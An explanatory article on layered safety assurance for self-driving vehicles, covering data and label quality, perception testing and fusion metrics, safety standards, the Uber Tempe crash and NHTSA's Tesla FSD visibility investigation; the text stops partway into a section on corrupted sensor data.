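# Layered Safety Assurance for Self-Driving Vehicles and AI Traffic Systems

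## What does it mean to check a driving AI layer by layer?

In layered safety assurance, engineers test each stage, or layer, of a self-driving vehicle's software separately, then use all the results together to argue that the vehicle is safe enough to use. One way to divide the software gives five layers: the data that the system learns from and receives, its perception of the road, its handling of traffic rules, its decisions under risk, and its intent, meaning the goals it pursues and the instructions it accepts.

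### Who is driving

The usual vocabulary comes from the engineering society SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation on any road). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the car steers, manages its speed or does both while a human driver watches the road and does the rest. From Level 3 upward, the hardware and software form an automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task while switched on.

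A Level 3 ADS still needs a person ready to take over. One built for freeway traffic jams may reach a crash scene it cannot handle. It then asks the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds to give them time. A Level 4 ADS must cope without that person. If something breaks, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, for instance by turning on the hazard lights and parking on the shoulder. Automatic emergency braking falls outside these levels because it intervenes only for a moment. The levels describe who does what by design, not how well the car does it.

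Below Level 5, every ADS is designed for particular roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, which standards call its operational design domain (ODD). One SAE International example is a vehicle that operates only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A test result holds only within such limits. For example, engineers who measure how many pedestrians a car detects at noon learn little about how well it detects them at dusk.

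### The pipeline and the five layers

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classic self-driving design as a chain of modules. Sensing collects raw readings from cameras, radar, lidar (a laser scanner) and other instruments. Perception turns the readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, while a separate step locates the car on a map. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. This design makes debugging easier because engineers can improve or replace one module at a time. Some newer cars instead use an end-to-end model, a single trained network that turns sensor input into a driving path.

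The five layers follow the chain only loosely. In the table, "labels" are annotations of what an image or laser scan contains, used to train or test a model.

| Layer | Place in the pipeline | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sensing, plus the recordings and labels behind the trained models | The readings or examples misrepresent the road or leave part of it out. |
| Perception | Perception and location on the map | The picture of the surroundings is wrong or late although the data were good. |
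| Rules | Planning, and any map that stores speed limits and signs | The system lacks a traffic rule that applies, or has it and breaks it. |
| Decisions | Prediction, planning and control | The car takes a bad risk although it has the right picture and the right rules. |
| Intent | Mostly outside the pipeline | The system pursues a goal or accepts an instruction that it should refuse, or carries on when it must stop. |

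Prediction belongs to the decision layer here because a forecast matters mainly through the risk it implies, though one could argue for moving it to the perception layer, since a forecast is part of how the car represents its surroundings. Control has no layer of its own, but engineers can check it along with decisions by comparing the path the planner chose with the path the car drove.

Intent barely appears in the pipeline. SAE International's definitions exclude the choice of destination and the timing of trips from the driving task. But they also allow a remote assistant to give a driverless car new goals during a trip, so somebody has to decide which of those goals the car may accept.

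### One crash, five causes

Take an invented case. At dusk a driverless car comes down a street with a 20 mph limit, and a woman steps out from behind a parked van 12 meters ahead. Suppose that hard braking slows the car at $a = 7$ meters per second squared. From speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before the brakes bite, the car stops in a distance

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 20 mph (8.9 meters per second) with a half-second delay, the car stops in about 10 meters and the woman is unhurt. With a full second's delay, it needs nearly 15 meters and hits her. At 30 mph, it needs about 19.5 meters and hits her even with the half-second delay.

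The fault may be in the data. Suppose the people who labeled the training images drew boxes only around pedestrians in full view. The detector learned to treat a pedestrian half hidden by a van as background, so it responds half a second late, once she is clear of the van. The same people labeled the test images, so these misses weren't counted and the detection rate (the share of real objects that the system finds) looked excellent.

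Perception can still fail even when the labels are correct. The camera detects the woman only faintly, the laser returns from her coat merge with those from the corner of the van, and for half a second the combined picture shows one large van but not the woman.

Or the failure could be in the rules. The car detects her at once and brakes promptly, but it was going too fast because the city lowered the limit on this street from 30 to 20 last month and the stored map still has 30.

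A car with a clear view and the correct speed limit can still misjudge the risk. For example, the prediction module may forecast that a pedestrian will pause at the edge of a van, as most people do, and the planner may delay hard braking by half a second to spare the passengers a jolt.

In the intent failure, everything checked so far works correctly, but a dispatcher has told the car to make up lost time, and the design lets a dispatcher's order override a speed limit. The car is therefore doing 30, above the limit. This could also be classed as a broken rule, but the repair is to restrict what dispatchers can order, since a better map would not help.

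A bystander's video would look much the same in all five cases, but the fixes would be quite different. Engineers might need to relabel images, change the sensor fusion (the step that combines the sensors' signals into one picture), update a map, give more weight to risk and less to comfort, or take a power away from the dispatcher.

In real crashes, several layers can fail together. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers a well-known example. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact. At 39 mph, the car's speed in the collision, a car travels nearly 100 meters in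 that time.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that Uber's software could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. For about five seconds, the software switched between classifying the victim as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of her movement and started a new prediction. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along the neighboring lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Perception and prediction both failed because of an assumption about rules, that people cross where the law expects them to.

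### Why a whole-vehicle test does not name the cause

A whole-vehicle test puts the complete car, real or simulated, through a scenario and records whether it crashes, breaks a rule or fails to finish. Engineers need this test because it is the only one that shows how the parts behave together, but it is much less useful for finding out what went wrong.

*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in Apollo, an open-source driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu. The car failed to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle although it had plenty of room. A faulty filter in the prediction module had discarded good forecasts for nearby vehicles and kept one that showed the other vehicle moving into the car's path. The planner's response was reasonable given that forecast, so a prediction fault looked like timid planning.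 Apollo's prediction module alone has more than 29,000 lines of code, and faults like this seldom produce an error message. Zheng and colleagues built a tool to trace them using recordings, design documents and source code. On real bugs, it placed the faulty piece of code among its top five candidates 77.8% of the time.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, ran two existing crash-finding tools for six hours each on Pylot, a research self-driving system, in a driving simulator. They attributed a failure to a module only if it had erred and every other module had worked properly. By that rule, 47 of the 98 failures found with the first tool and 190 of the 265 found with the second could not be attributed to a single module. Usually, several modules had erred before the collision in these cases. The proportions may not carry over to a commercial car, because they come from one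 research system and depend on how large an error the tester is willing to overlook.

To sort out such cases, a tester needs to grade each module by its own standard and on the input it actually received. Wang and colleagues compare perception's output with the true positions of objects in the simulator. They compare each prediction with the object's true later path, shifted by perception's position error so that this error does not count against prediction. A planned path counts as wrong if it hits objects where the earlier modules expected them to be, so a planner that steers straight at a pedestrian whom perception missed is not marked wrong.

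Testing only the modules is also inadequate. Wang and colleagues also took 100 uneventful runs and disturbed the output of one module at a time, repeating each experiment three times. Distorting the boxes that perception draws around objects by up to 10% caused an average of 3% of runs to fail, and distorting them by up to 50% caused 19% to fail. Shifting forecast positions by up to 0.1 meters caused failures in 1% of runs, and shifting them by up to a meter caused failures in 45%. Many module errors are therefore harmless, and passing a layer's test means little until someone has shown how the test result relates to failures on the road.

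### Before release and on the road

Most layer checks take place before release. Engineers audit labels, replay recordings, run simulations and drive on test tracks. They have the advantage of knowing the right answer, since a simulator, for example, stores the true position of every pedestrian. But they can test only the situations they have thought of or happened to record.

On the road, the car meets the actual situation, but nobody supplies the correct answer. According to guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), a complete and objective scene can exist only in simulation, and what a car perceives is an incomplete and possibly erroneous projection of it. A runtime monitor, a separate check that watches the system while it drives and can trigger a safer response, therefore has to look for signs of trouble that can be detected without knowing the correct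 answer. On the street with the van, it might compare the raw laser returns with the list of detected objects and brake if the returns show something solid in the path that is missing from the list. That would help if the labels or the perception software were at fault, but it would not address the outdated speed limit.

At Levels 1 and 2, the human driver monitors the system's driving. Under SAE International's definitions, the ADS must monitor its own driving from Level 3 upward, and at Level 4 it must also monitor the vehicle. If a bad brake caliper pulls a Level 4 car to the left, the ADS has to recognize the drift, correct it and bring the car to a safe stop. Operating limits need the same attention. An ADS designed only for daylight should not drive at dusk, even if its layers work well during the day.

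Manufacturers also keep collecting incidents from cars in use. A near miss behind a van in one city can become a test that the next version of the software must pass before release.

### The safety case and the standards

A safety case combines all these results into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it in terms of a particular application in a specified environment. For the invented car, the top claim might be that it can share certain streets with pedestrians, at certain hours, without unreasonable risk. Narrower claims would support it: that the labels include half-hidden people at dusk, that perception finds such people within half a second, and that the speed limits on the map are current. Each claim needs its own evidence.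 A critic can then challenge any of them, or challenge the inference that the car is safe because the separate results are good.

Four standards divide the territory:

- ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead sensor or a programming error.
- ISO 21448, in full ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers a system that is free of such faults and still not good enough, like a working camera that cannot pick out a dark coat at dusk.
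- ISO/PAS 8800, in full ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI elements such as trained models, including the datasets behind them.
- UL 4600, in full UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision.

Dividing the problem into five layers (data, perception, rules, decisions and intent) is one approach, though no standard prescribes exactly these five. They resemble a general scheme that runs from data through information, knowledge and wisdom to purpose. ISO 21448 has separate clauses for verifying sensing, planning, actuation (the physical steering and braking) and the integrated system. *Design and Knowledge Requirements for Human-Machine Hybrid Intelligence in Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Elgendy, Teern and colleagues, lists six layers, including one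 for estimating risk.

Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, a report for the European Commission, also count five layers, but theirs are localization, scene understanding, path planning, control and user interaction. They assessed the vehicle as a whole, however, because they wanted to apply every criterion for trustworthy AI, including privacy and accountability as well as safety.

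Their user-interaction layer has no counterpart in the other five, and the Tempe crash is a good argument for it. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. If a car relies on a human supervisor, its safety case also needs evidence about the supervisor.

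## How can sensor data and labels be shown to be good enough?

One claim in the invented car's safety case was that the labels include half-hidden people at dusk. To support it, engineers have to decide how many such people the dataset needs, record and label them, check the labels, and keep the dataset current as streets change. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, sets out a dataset lifecycle for this work, from safety analysis and requirements through design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance.

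The specification leaves each developer to set and justify its own thresholds. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for it to set detailed requirements that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

### From a safety requirement to a dataset

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2025) turn this lifecycle into measurable targets in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*. They derive dataset requirements from what the AI must do and where it must do it, then check these requirements against nine properties taken from ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability.

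Analysts also search for gaps in the requirements. In a hazard and operability study, they apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each item. For example, when they apply "no" to nighttime pedestrians, they ask whether the dataset has any. In a fault tree analysis, they work backward from an accident to the shortfalls in the data that could have caused it.

Engineers next choose the sensors and routes, collect the data, and divide the recordings into a training set, a development set for tuning the model and a test set for the final evaluation. These sets must be independent. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a model trained on one frame and tested on the next can score well by memorization. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which the training and test recordings often cover the same places. When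 the researchers separated the sets geographically, the scores of models that build road maps dropped significantly.

During labeling, people or software mark the objects in each recording. Software now drafts many of the labels, and people correct them. Abbaspour and colleagues report that SAM2, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, reduces manual effort by 33% to 36% with almost no loss of accuracy. Curation means choosing which recordings to keep, preferring those that fill a gap in the requirements.

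After release, engineers use incidents from cars on the road to correct the labels, retrain the model and redeploy it. Each retrained model needs new tests, because changing the training data can alter the model's behavior in situations that seem unrelated.

The paper's case study follows a camera model that assigns every part of an image to a class such as road or pedestrian. One requirement is that the training and development sets contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. Reviewers first check that the requirement is unambiguous, that it traces back to a requirement on the AI system, and that 10,000 images are enough for the operating limits. A simple test follows. If $N$ is the number of images and $A$ the number with annotations, the dataset passes only when

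$$N \geq 10{,}000 \quad \text{and} \quad A = N.$$

A dataset of 11,000 annotated images passes, and one of 9,000 fails. A dataset of 11,000 images also fails if only 9,500 are annotated, and engineers can then tell that the other 1,500 were not put through the annotation step.

A second requirement allows at most 70% of a labeled pedestrian to be hidden. Tests at this limit pass 70.0%, fail 70.1%, and also fail an incorrectly measured 70.0%. Finally, engineers use their experience to guess what else could go wrong. They choose shadows, which can hide pedestrians and which a model may mistake for obstacles, and add simulated shadow scenes to the test set.

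The numbers are illustrative, and these targets would be weak safety evidence. Ten thousand images of an empty highway would meet the first target, and so would images in which the labelers had overlooked a pedestrian. The second target excludes the woman behind the van until 30% of her is visible. A better requirement for the invented car might be 2,000 different pedestrians at dusk, between 30% and 90% hidden, on streets absent from the training set. The evidence would then be a count of these pedestrians and an independent check of their labels.

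### What counts as good data

*A Novel Multi-layer Task-centric and Data Quality Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Chen and Sha, 2025) defines data quality by what a particular driving task needs. The definitions in the table follow the paper's.

| Dimension | Meaning | Driving example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Everything the task needs is present, including a label for every relevant object. | A woman half hidden by a van has no label. |
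| Correctness | Values and labels match the real objects, positions and attributes. | The box around a truck ends two meters short of its tail. |
| Consistency | Sensors agree with each other, and data and labels agree over time. | A stroller is a "pedestrian" in one frame and "debris" in the next. |
| Timeliness | Data arrive and go through processing before a deadline. | At 30 mph, the car travels 2.7 meters while it waits for a scan that is 0.2 seconds late. |
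| Redundancy | Overlapping information does not improve performance on the task. | Two cameras supply nearly the same view of a parked car. |

The same data can be good for one task and useless for another. For example, laser returns from buildings are clutter when a car is driving on a highway, but they help it work out its position when it parks.

Redundancy is an odd item on this list, because safety engineers usually want it. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a training set can have too much. They used a ten-scene subset of nuScenes, with 404 frames, out of the 1,000 scenes in the full dataset. The recording car had six cameras, and neighboring cameras overlapped by 15 or 20 degrees, so the same object often appeared in two images. For each labeled box $b$, the researchers calculated how much of it fell inside the image:

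$$\text{score}(b) = \frac{\text{area of the box inside the image}}{\text{area of the full box}}.$$

When two cameras showed the same object and the scores differed by more than a threshold, the researchers kept the fuller box and dropped the other. They raised the threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, where a threshold of 1 kept every box, and trained YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on each resulting dataset.

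In 1,401 images containing 12,286 objects, their baseline detector found 63% of the objects, and 78% of its detections were correct. It scored 0.72 out of 1 on mean average precision, a measure that accounts for both missed objects and false detections. On the overlapping camera pairs, detectors trained on fewer boxes could match or beat those trained on all of them. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that camera and lidar data duplicated each other mostly close to the car. Removing close-range lidar data up to a suitable distance had little effect on detection.

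Ten scenes and one camera detector are weak evidence for a general rule, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The first experiment is about efficient training, so it doesn't justify removing overlapping sensors from a car. I would be wary of applying the second to live driving, because a car has the least time to recover from a sensor failure when objects are nearby.

### Finding missing and wrong labels

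A missing label does the most harm when the detector misses the same object. Suppose that 10,000 pedestrians appear in a set of test recordings. The labelers omit 300 of them, all half hidden by parked cars, and the detector, which learned from the same team's labels, misses those same 300. It finds 9,603 of the 9,700 labeled pedestrians. The measured and true detection rates are

$$\frac{9{,}603}{9{,}700} = 99\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{9{,}603}{10{,}000} \approx 96\%.$$

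The test counts 97 missed pedestrians when there are 397. Labeling ten times as much data in the same way would give the same wrong answer with more apparent certainty.

The measured rate is wrong because the labelers and the detector tended to miss the same people. If the labelers had omitted 300 people at random, the detector would have found about 297 of them, and the measured rate of 99% would have been right. Those 297 would also have counted as false alarms, because no label matched them, and anyone reviewing the false alarms would have found the missing labels.

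One way to estimate the omissions is to have a second team label the same recordings without seeing the first team's work. Say the first team marks 9,700 pedestrians, the second marks 9,600, and 9,312 people appear in both sets. If the teams miss people independently, the estimated total is

$$\frac{9{,}700 \times 9{,}600}{9{,}312} = 10{,}000.$$

Ecologists estimate animal populations with the same formula. The formula underestimates the total if both teams miss the same half-hidden people, so the second team needs information the first lacked, such as lidar data or later frames. A labeler who sees the woman step out from behind the van can rewind the recording and mark where she was a second earlier.

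Auditors can also check a random sample of labels. If they examine 300 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the labels are wrong. To find objects that were never labeled, they have to search whole frames.

Labeling all the data a second time is expensive, so engineers use software to find suspicious labels. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method for driving data. An engineer chooses features such as an object's size or speed, and the software learns from existing labels which values are normal. It then ranks labels by how unusual they are. For example, a car that appears to move at 300 mph is probably a labeling error.

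Newer checks use general-purpose models. Abbaspour and colleagues combine SAM, an earlier version of the outlining model, with OpenCLIP, which matches images to text. Such a check could find some of the 300 missing pedestrians, but only if its models recognize people the detector misses.

Any label error rate also depends on how much error the auditor tolerates. Zhou and colleagues noticed boxes that were centered correctly on an object but were the wrong size. An error of 20 centimeters hardly matters for a car 80 meters away, but it could matter a great deal when parking.

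### Covering the operating limits

Correct labels don't help with situations that are missing from the dataset. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes OASISS, a three-step method to look for such gaps. Warwick researchers developed it with Wayve, a British self-driving software company.

The first is completeness. Evaluators check whether the training and test scenarios cover the system's operating limits and the conditions it is likely to meet, which may fall outside those limits. For example, a car may not be designed for snow, but if it will drive in London, where it occasionally snows, the datasets should include snow so developers can check that the car handles it safely.

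In the second step, representativeness, evaluators compare how often conditions appear in the data with how often they occur where the system will be used. For a rainy city, the data should reflect how rainfall there varies over time. The third step is an acceptability argument, in which the developer explains why the system is safe despite any remaining gaps. A company might justify having little snow data by showing that it keeps its cars parked whenever snow is forecast. The framework does not reduce safety to a score, because someone still has to judge whether that argument is good enough.

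Covering every combination of driving conditions quickly becomes impractical. Five attributes, such as weather and lighting, with four values each make $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. A tester might settle for covering every pair of values from different attributes, of which there are 160. Finer details add many more combinations. Matt3r's *OASISS micro parameters and the real work of safer autonomy*, a company blog post, lists the angle of the light, the reflectivity of clothing and the wear on lane markings among the details that can make a model fail.

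Any coverage figure also depends on which operating conditions people chose to list. Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that descriptions of where a system will operate rest on human understanding of how conditions vary, and that these descriptions shape both data collection and testing. If nobody lists low sun on a wet road, a dataset without it can still reach 100% coverage.

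Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If a half-hidden pedestrian at dusk appears in one of every 10,000 images, a representative test set of 10,000 images has about a 37% chance of containing none. Engineers therefore need a separate test set in which dangerous scenes are far more common than on real roads, and they have to weight the results by how often those scenes really occur.

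Synthetic data can supply many of these scenes. A simulator can place a child behind a van a thousand times, each with the sun at a different angle, without endangering anyone. Abbaspour and colleagues describe Adver-City, a dataset that uses the CARLA driving simulator to recreate dangerous road layouts from real accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog.

But a simulator cannot show how often a situation occurs on real roads, and it produces only situations that its designers or training data allow for. Zhou and colleagues note that current simulators vary the weather and traffic but assume perfect data, with no sensor noise or clock drift. In the case study, passing the simulated shadow scenes would therefore be good evidence about real shadows only if engineers had also shown that the detector responds the same way to real and simulated shadows.

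### Checking the data while the car drives

Even an excellent dataset is of little use if mud covers the camera. As a car moves, the scene shifts across the image while a splash of mud stays in the same place, so software can look for patches that remain still or blurred over many frames. Direct sun drives part of the image to maximum brightness. Fog is harder to recognize because it lowers contrast gradually and has no clear edge. Radar can help because if it detects a vehicle ahead and the camera does not, one of them is probably wrong.

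Miscalibration means the software has the wrong position or angle for a sensor, perhaps because something knocked the sensor. An error of one degree makes an object that is 50 meters ahead appear about 0.9 meters to the side of its true position, which could make a parked car seem to be in the driving lane. To detect miscalibration, software can project lidar points onto the camera image and check whether the edges of objects line up.

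Clock drift can look like a calibration error. If the clocks of two sensors differ by 0.05 seconds, a car approaching at a combined speed of 60 mph appears in two places 1.3 meters apart. That gap disappears when both cars stop, but a calibration error remains, so comparing the sensors at different speeds helps separate the two faults.

Abbaspour and colleagues also describe more general monitors. Some measure how much the live data differ from the training data, and others detect drops in the model's confidence. These monitors can flag unusual data that are harmless and miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

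### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating whether one such monitor, in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, works well enough. Despite its name, FSD is only a driver-assistance system. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver.

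NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closes the first stage, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD did not recognize common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

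Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labeling had prevented it from identifying and analyzing crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The problem resembles the one in the worked example, but with missing crashes instead of missing pedestrians.

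On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically comes before a safety recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Electrek says the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first stage.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, asks for much of the evidence that a dataset safety case would contain. It requests the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in the monitor's training, validation and test data, and how often the monitor misses bad visibility or reports it wrongly. It also requests ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the monitor, and the times between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognizing it and the driver receiving an alert.

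NHTSA also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. A higher threshold for declaring the view degraded produces fewer false alarms, but it can also cause the monitor to miss more real cases, so NHTSA asks what trade-offs Tesla observed. It also wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

Tesla's answers were due by August 12, 2026. As of early December, the investigation appears to be still open, with no recall announced.

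## How is perception tested when several sensors are combined?

Even with good data from every sensor, a car's software can combine the data incorrectly, as when the invented car's software merged the woman and the van into one object. The stage at which the software combines the signals affects how much a tester can learn about such a miss.

### Early, middle and late fusion

Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, divide designs that combine cameras and lidar into early, middle and late fusion.

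Early fusion adds image information to the laser points before the lidar detector runs. One method, PointPainting, sorts the image's pixels into classes such as person and road. It then projects each laser point onto the image, labels it with the class of the pixel where it lands, and passes the "painted" points to the detector.

In middle fusion, one network turns the images into grids of learned numbers, called features, and another does the same with the laser points. A later stage merges the two sets and draws boxes around objects. Many systems first place both sets on a common map seen from above, called the bird's-eye view. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the mainstream approach. BEVFusion is a widely tested example.

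In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector. A final step matches the boxes from the two detectors and adjusts the confidence in each box.

| Design | What a tester can inspect | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The pixel classes, the painted points and the final boxes | Whether lidar alone would have found the object |
| Middle | The final boxes, with both sensors on or with one switched off | What the merged features represent, and so why a particular object disappeared |
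| Late | Each sensor's list of objects and the merged list | Faint evidence that a detector discarded before the merge |

With late fusion, a tester might find that the woman was on the camera's list at low confidence, was missing from the lidar's list, and dropped out when the lists merged. With middle fusion, the tester would have only the van to look at. But middle fusion can combine two faint signals that separate detectors would each have discarded, so late fusion may miss more people even though it is easier to inspect.

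### What the standard scores measure

Precision is the share of a system's detections that are correct. A detector assigns a confidence score to each box, and engineers set a minimum score for accepting it. A higher threshold usually raises precision but lowers the detection rate. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against detection rate.

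Someone also has to decide what counts as correct. Under the rules in *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, a detection matches a labeled object of the same class if their centers are close enough on the ground. The rules use four distance limits $d$ (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 meters) and ten classes $c$, such as cars and pedestrians. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all 40 combinations:

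$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{c}\sum_{d}\text{AP}_{c,d}.$$

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP and half to the quality of the matched boxes. It uses five average errors $e_i$, for position, size, orientation, speed and attributes (such as whether a person is sitting or standing):

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,e_i)\bigr)\right].$$

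PointPillars, a lidar detector, had an mAP of 0.305 and errors of 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37. Its NDS was therefore $(1.525 + 3.00)/10$, or about 45%. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still uses this protocol.

The averages can hide large differences between object classes. MonoDIS, a camera detector, had almost the same mAP as PointPillars, 30.4% against 30.5%, but its AP on bicycles was 24.5%, compared with 1.1% for PointPillars. PointPillars still had an NDS seven points higher because it was better at estimating position and speed.

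An average over frames also doesn't show how misses are spread over time. At ten frames per second, 100 missed detections could be 100 separate single-frame misses or one cyclist missed for ten seconds. For tracking, nuScenes therefore measures how long a system takes to first find an object and the longest time it then loses it.

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) used the CARLA simulator to search for perception errors that made the car crash while keeping its nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) high. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, only one missed detection in 390, plus position errors averaging 6 centimeters, caused a collision with an NDS of 98%.

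The car had already been tuned so that 100 random samples of typical errors in each scenario caused no collision. Small random changes to the harmful errors also tended to prevent the crash. So the experiment shows that a high score cannot rule out a crash, but it doesn't estimate how often one would happen.

### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

A missed car in a distant parking lot and a missed car directly ahead count equally in mAP. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed running a planner twice, once with the labeled objects and once with the detected ones, and measuring how much the plan changes. Their planner produces a probability map of where the car will be at each moment over the next few seconds. If $o^*$ stands for the labeled objects and $A(s)$ for what detector $A$ finds in sensor data $s$,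 the score is

$$\text{PKL}(A)=\sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid A(s))\bigr).$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position $\Delta$ seconds from now, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. According to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), a perfect detector scores 0. A falsely detected truck in the car's lane raises the score sharply because the planner now predicts that the car will stop.

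Philion and colleagues then chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS rated different sets of errors as more dangerous. Online workers gave 730 responses, 79% of which matched PKL's rating. These responses are evidence about people's intuitions, and some of the workers' comments suggested they had misunderstood the task.

Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge and found it only somewhat correlated with mAP. This does not show that PKL ranks detectors better. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) objects that PKL may change drastically with the choice of planner and that its size is hard to interpret. For example, an engineer whose detector gets a PKL of 5 still has to find out what went wrong.

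In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) installed 16 lidar detectors, one at a time, in the same simulated car and drove 36 routes with each. The correlation with the number of collisions was 0.91 for NDS and 0.90 for average precision. The better of two planner-based measures, which compared planned paths by the distance between them, reached only 0.77. Average precision with extra weight on nearby objects did best, at 0.96. The study used a single planner and did not test PKL itself, but the result is a good reason not to rely on planner-based scores alone.

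Later metrics mostly keep the boxes but change how errors count. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) tested a planner with perfect detections, then with every object within 20 meters shifted by 0.6 meters. The mAP was about 83% whether objects were shifted closer or farther away. But the simulated driving score, 0.928 with perfect detections, rose slightly to 0.935 with the closer shift and fell to 0.858 with the farther one. The paper's planning-aware mAP, which rejects a detection that places an object's nearest surface more than half a meter too far away, was 77% for the closer shift and 25% for the farther one.

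Planning-aware mAP penalized errors on distant objects too heavily, though. When Tanaka and colleagues moved objects that were already beyond 20 meters even farther away, it again fell to 25%, while the driving score hardly changed, at 0.925.

They also measured how processing delay affects accuracy, by comparing each detection with the object's position when the computation finished. Without counting delay, BEVFusion had a higher mAP than a lidar-only detector, 68.4% against 64.3%. But it took 119 milliseconds per scan instead of 80, and with that delay included it scored lower, 49.2% against 53.6%. Faster software on the same graphics card cut the delays to 20 and 9 milliseconds and put BEVFusion ahead again, so a perception score that includes delay depends on the computer and software running the detector.

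Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, score whether a predicted box covers the real object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. The average of this score and NDS had a correlation of 0.93 with the simulated collision rate, compared with 0.81 for NDS alone and 0.70 for mAP. When they put more weight on the near side of objects in training an end-to-end model, its collision rate in tests on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. Its NDS also fell by about one point, so a developer who selected models by NDS would have rejected the safer one.

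Other recent proposals broaden the score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes detection time, and *EPSM* (2025) scores objects and lanes together. I would report several of these scores alongside the detection rate for each class and distance, because the correlations come from simulators and differ a lot between studies. Schreier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between mAP and collisions, while Liao and colleagues found 0.70.

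### Fog, snow and broken sensors

To test fusion in bad conditions, researchers usually take existing recordings, damage them by computer and run the detector again. Beemelmanns and colleagues did this to nuScenes in ten ways:

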